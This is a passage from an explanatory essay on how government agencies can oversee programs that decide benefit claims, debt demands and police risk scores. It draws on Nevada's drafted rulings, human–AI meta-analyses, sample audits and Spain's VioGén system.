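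Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the promised savings would materialise "only if the review is very cursory". This is a fair objection to Stanfield's three to five minutes, but it is too strong for long cases, because part of the saving comes from not having to type the ruling or look up the law.

The referee's signature can also make an error harder to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at the same organisation, pointed out that a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. If the program's output includes a made-up fact and the referee misses it, the claimant may be unable to get the ruling overturned. The court would defer to the referee, who is supposed to have weighed the evidence, even though nobody had weighed it on that point.

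### Experiments on people working with programs

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working alone with people assisted by a program. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations so that results measured in different units could be combined.

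People working with a program did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the program alone, by 0.23. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an official does when granting or refusing a claim, that shortfall was 0.27.

It mattered most which of the two was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the program, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the program outperformed people, adding them made its results worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate program for different tasks:

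| Task | Program alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people reduced the error rate from 27 to 10 per cent, a net effect equal to catching 63 per cent of the errors. With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27 to 31 per cent, so accepting every output would have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the program. If so, an agency has to find out how good its officials are at the task without the program, rather than assume that they will catch half the errors.

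Most of those experiments predate systems that write fluent text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026), by the same researchers, covers these newer systems and reports similar results. Across 420 papers, people with a program did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with a program did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the program alone, whichever was better. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

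Part of the shortfall may come from comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the program. When the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which does better in a small experiment, so the better score tends to overstate the ability behind it. The experiments also differ from administrative work in that many used people recruited online rather than trained officials, and they measured performance on the task, not whether someone heard the claimant or could explain the decision to her.

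If the law bars an agency from letting a program decide alone, the more relevant comparison is between people using the program and people working without it, and that comparison favours using the program. If the agency is free to choose, the averages suggest that adding a reviewer may not improve a program that already does better than its staff.

Dividing the work between a person and a program may help more than having both make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the task was associated with better results, though this does not prove that it caused them. Nevada could apply this by having the referee settle the facts and the outcome, and having the program find the relevant law and write the ruling.

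### Do persuasive drafts weaken review?

A drafted ruling gives an official three pages of reasons to assess, rather than just a number to accept or reject, such as a risk score of 17. Those reasons are written as confidently when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the law professor Pasquale (2025) worries that Nevada's referees will sign plausible rulings to increase their measured productivity. Until now, having to write reasons has forced them to consider the evidence.

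Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether a more persuasive program makes officials worse reviewers. The shortfall Vaccaro and colleagues measured grew from 0.23 in the older experiments to 0.35 with generative systems, but the margins of error overlap, and newer programs may be harder to improve on.

Written reasons can also make errors easier to catch. A referee can look up a statute that the draft cites, but can do little to check a score given without reasons. Whether explanations help seems to depend largely on whether she learns from her mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Explanations tended to help when people were told after each case whether they had been right, and were associated with worse results when they were not told.

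Officials rarely get such feedback. If a claimant accepts a wrongful refusal because she is too tired to appeal, the official who signed it will never learn it was wrong. An agency could at least send each official the outcomes of appeals and audits in their own cases.

Nevada could use old appeals to test whether persuasive drafts make referees more likely to miss errors. It would insert the same error into a polished ruling and a one-line recommendation, give each version to half the referees, and compare how many notice it. If far fewer referees caught the error in the polished ruling, referees could record their own decisions before opening drafts in future appeals.

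Courts may also object when officials rely on a summary, even a good one. Pasquale describes *Tickner v Chapman*, in which an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary of them. The court held that staff could help him understand the material, but that he had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them. A similar duty would require a referee to read more than the draft, which would use up much of the time the draft saved.

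### Automating only favourable decisions

An agency could let a program grant claims and send every proposed refusal to an official. This limits wrongful refusals and keeps the program's speed for most applicants.

Suppose the program recommends paying 14,000 of the 20,000 claims each week. Those people get their money at once. Officials still decide only 400 of the other 6,000, so 145,600 people are waiting after 26 weeks instead of 509,600. The agency would need more officials, but far fewer than if officials decided every claim.

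The remaining errors are mostly wrongful payments, which the public pays for unless the agency tries to recover the money. If it does, recipients can end up in debt, as thousands of Dutch parents did. A rule against recovering money from honest claimants when the program made the mistake would prevent this. Officials would also have to check some payments, because dishonest applicants might learn which answers the program accepts.

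The people left in the queue would often have unusual circumstances, such as casual work or foreign documents, but may be just as entitled as anyone else. Some decisions also favour one person and put another at risk, as when closing a child-protection report helps the parents but may endanger the child. Pasquale accepts automation in simple, low-stakes cases, such as online fishing licences, if applicants can appeal to a person fairly soon.

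### Capping the number of decisions

If the program decides alone but may issue only 400 decisions a week, it makes 3,120 errors in 26 weeks instead of 156,000. The cap achieves 99 per cent of the reduction in errors that officials would achieve, without anyone reading a file. It limits the number of people harmed before the agency finds a fault and keeps staff costs low and treatment uniform, but it gives up almost all of the program's speed.

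A cap therefore suits debt demands and penalties better than benefit claims. An agency could start with a cap of 400 demands a week and double it every four weeks, as long as independent checks found no serious fault. The cap would reach 12,800 a week in the sixth four-week period. If the checks revealed the 30 per cent error rate after the first four weeks, the agency would have sent wrong demands to 480 people.

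The cap protects people only as long as it stays in place, and an agency that has promised the government large savings will want to raise it early. Legislators should therefore probably set the conditions for an increase in advance. A cap also does not protect the people whose cases fall within it.

### Checking random samples

Officials can also use their time to test the program. It decides all 20,000 cases, and each week officials decide a random sample again without seeing its results. These checks mainly mean that a faulty program is halted sooner, and they don't slow decisions while the program works properly.

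Officials can detect a frequent fault quickly by checking a small sample of cases. If 30 per cent of decisions are wrong and officials catch half the errors, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 20. If the agency holds back each week's decisions for a few days until officials have checked the sample, it can stop a faulty batch before anyone receives a letter.

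Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose one case in 2,000 goes wrong because the program misreads an uncommon kind of pension. That affects ten people a week, but a weekly sample of 400 will include one only every five weeks on average. If officials catch half of these errors, they will typically take about ten weeks to notice the first one, by which time around 100 people will have had a wrong decision. Complaints and appeals are still necessary for such cases.

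The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, notes that even random audits cost money and that the people calling for them cannot always order them. Audit results also need to have consequences, since Australian officials had plenty of evidence of Robodebt's errors but kept the program running. A rule that automatically suspends adverse decisions when the error rate in a sample exceeds, say, 5 per cent would make it harder for managers to continue a program despite such evidence. The officials who check the sample must also be free to question the rule behind the program.

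### Overrides in one direction

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, an agency can let officials correct the program only towards the safer result. Spain's VioGén is often described as working this way. Police use it to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer completes a form about the violence, the man, and the woman's situation. The program then calculates a risk level, which determines the protective measures police must take.

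Speed matters because the police have to finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station. They had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007, according to the Spanish police protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) and Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGen System* report that officers can raise the score. A rule that let officers raise the score but not lower it would limit the harm when an officer wrongly dismissed a danger, because the woman would still get at least the protection the program recommended. It would keep the program's speed and let officers act on warning signs that the form does not cover. However, police would spend time on some women who turned out to be at lower risk.

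In practice, officers using VioGén do not seem to be limited to raising its risk rating. The 2025 protocol allows them, in general terms, to change the result when they have information that justifies it, and gives them the final decision. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the program rated a woman's risk as low and officers changed it to "not appreciated", then the lowest level, without further inquiry. In 2020 Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. A ban on lowering the result would have prevented that change, although "low" may also have understated her risk.

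The protocol abolished the "not appreciated" level from 30 June 2025, so "low" is now the minimum. This protects women from the same mistake without restricting officers' judgment about the higher levels.

Officers are free to change the program's scores but accept about 95 per cent of them, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so it may be out of date. At that rate, officers would change at most 50 of every 1,000 results, and a one-way rule could help only the women in those cases whose risk the program had underestimated.

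The Star also reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. This does not by itself prove that the program ranks women badly, because many of the women it assesses are in those two groups. If 80 per cent of all assessed women were, compared with 56 per cent of those killed, the program would have placed the women who were killed in the higher groups more often than average. Still, the 55 women depended on an officer noticing something that the program had missed.

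In a benefits office, a one-way rule would let officials overturn a program's refusals but not its approvals. It would protect claimants from both the program's wrongful refusals and an official's prejudice, provided officials had time to read the refusals. In Australia's aged care scheme, the rule would let assessors raise a person's funding level but never lower it, so the government would have to budget for the increases.
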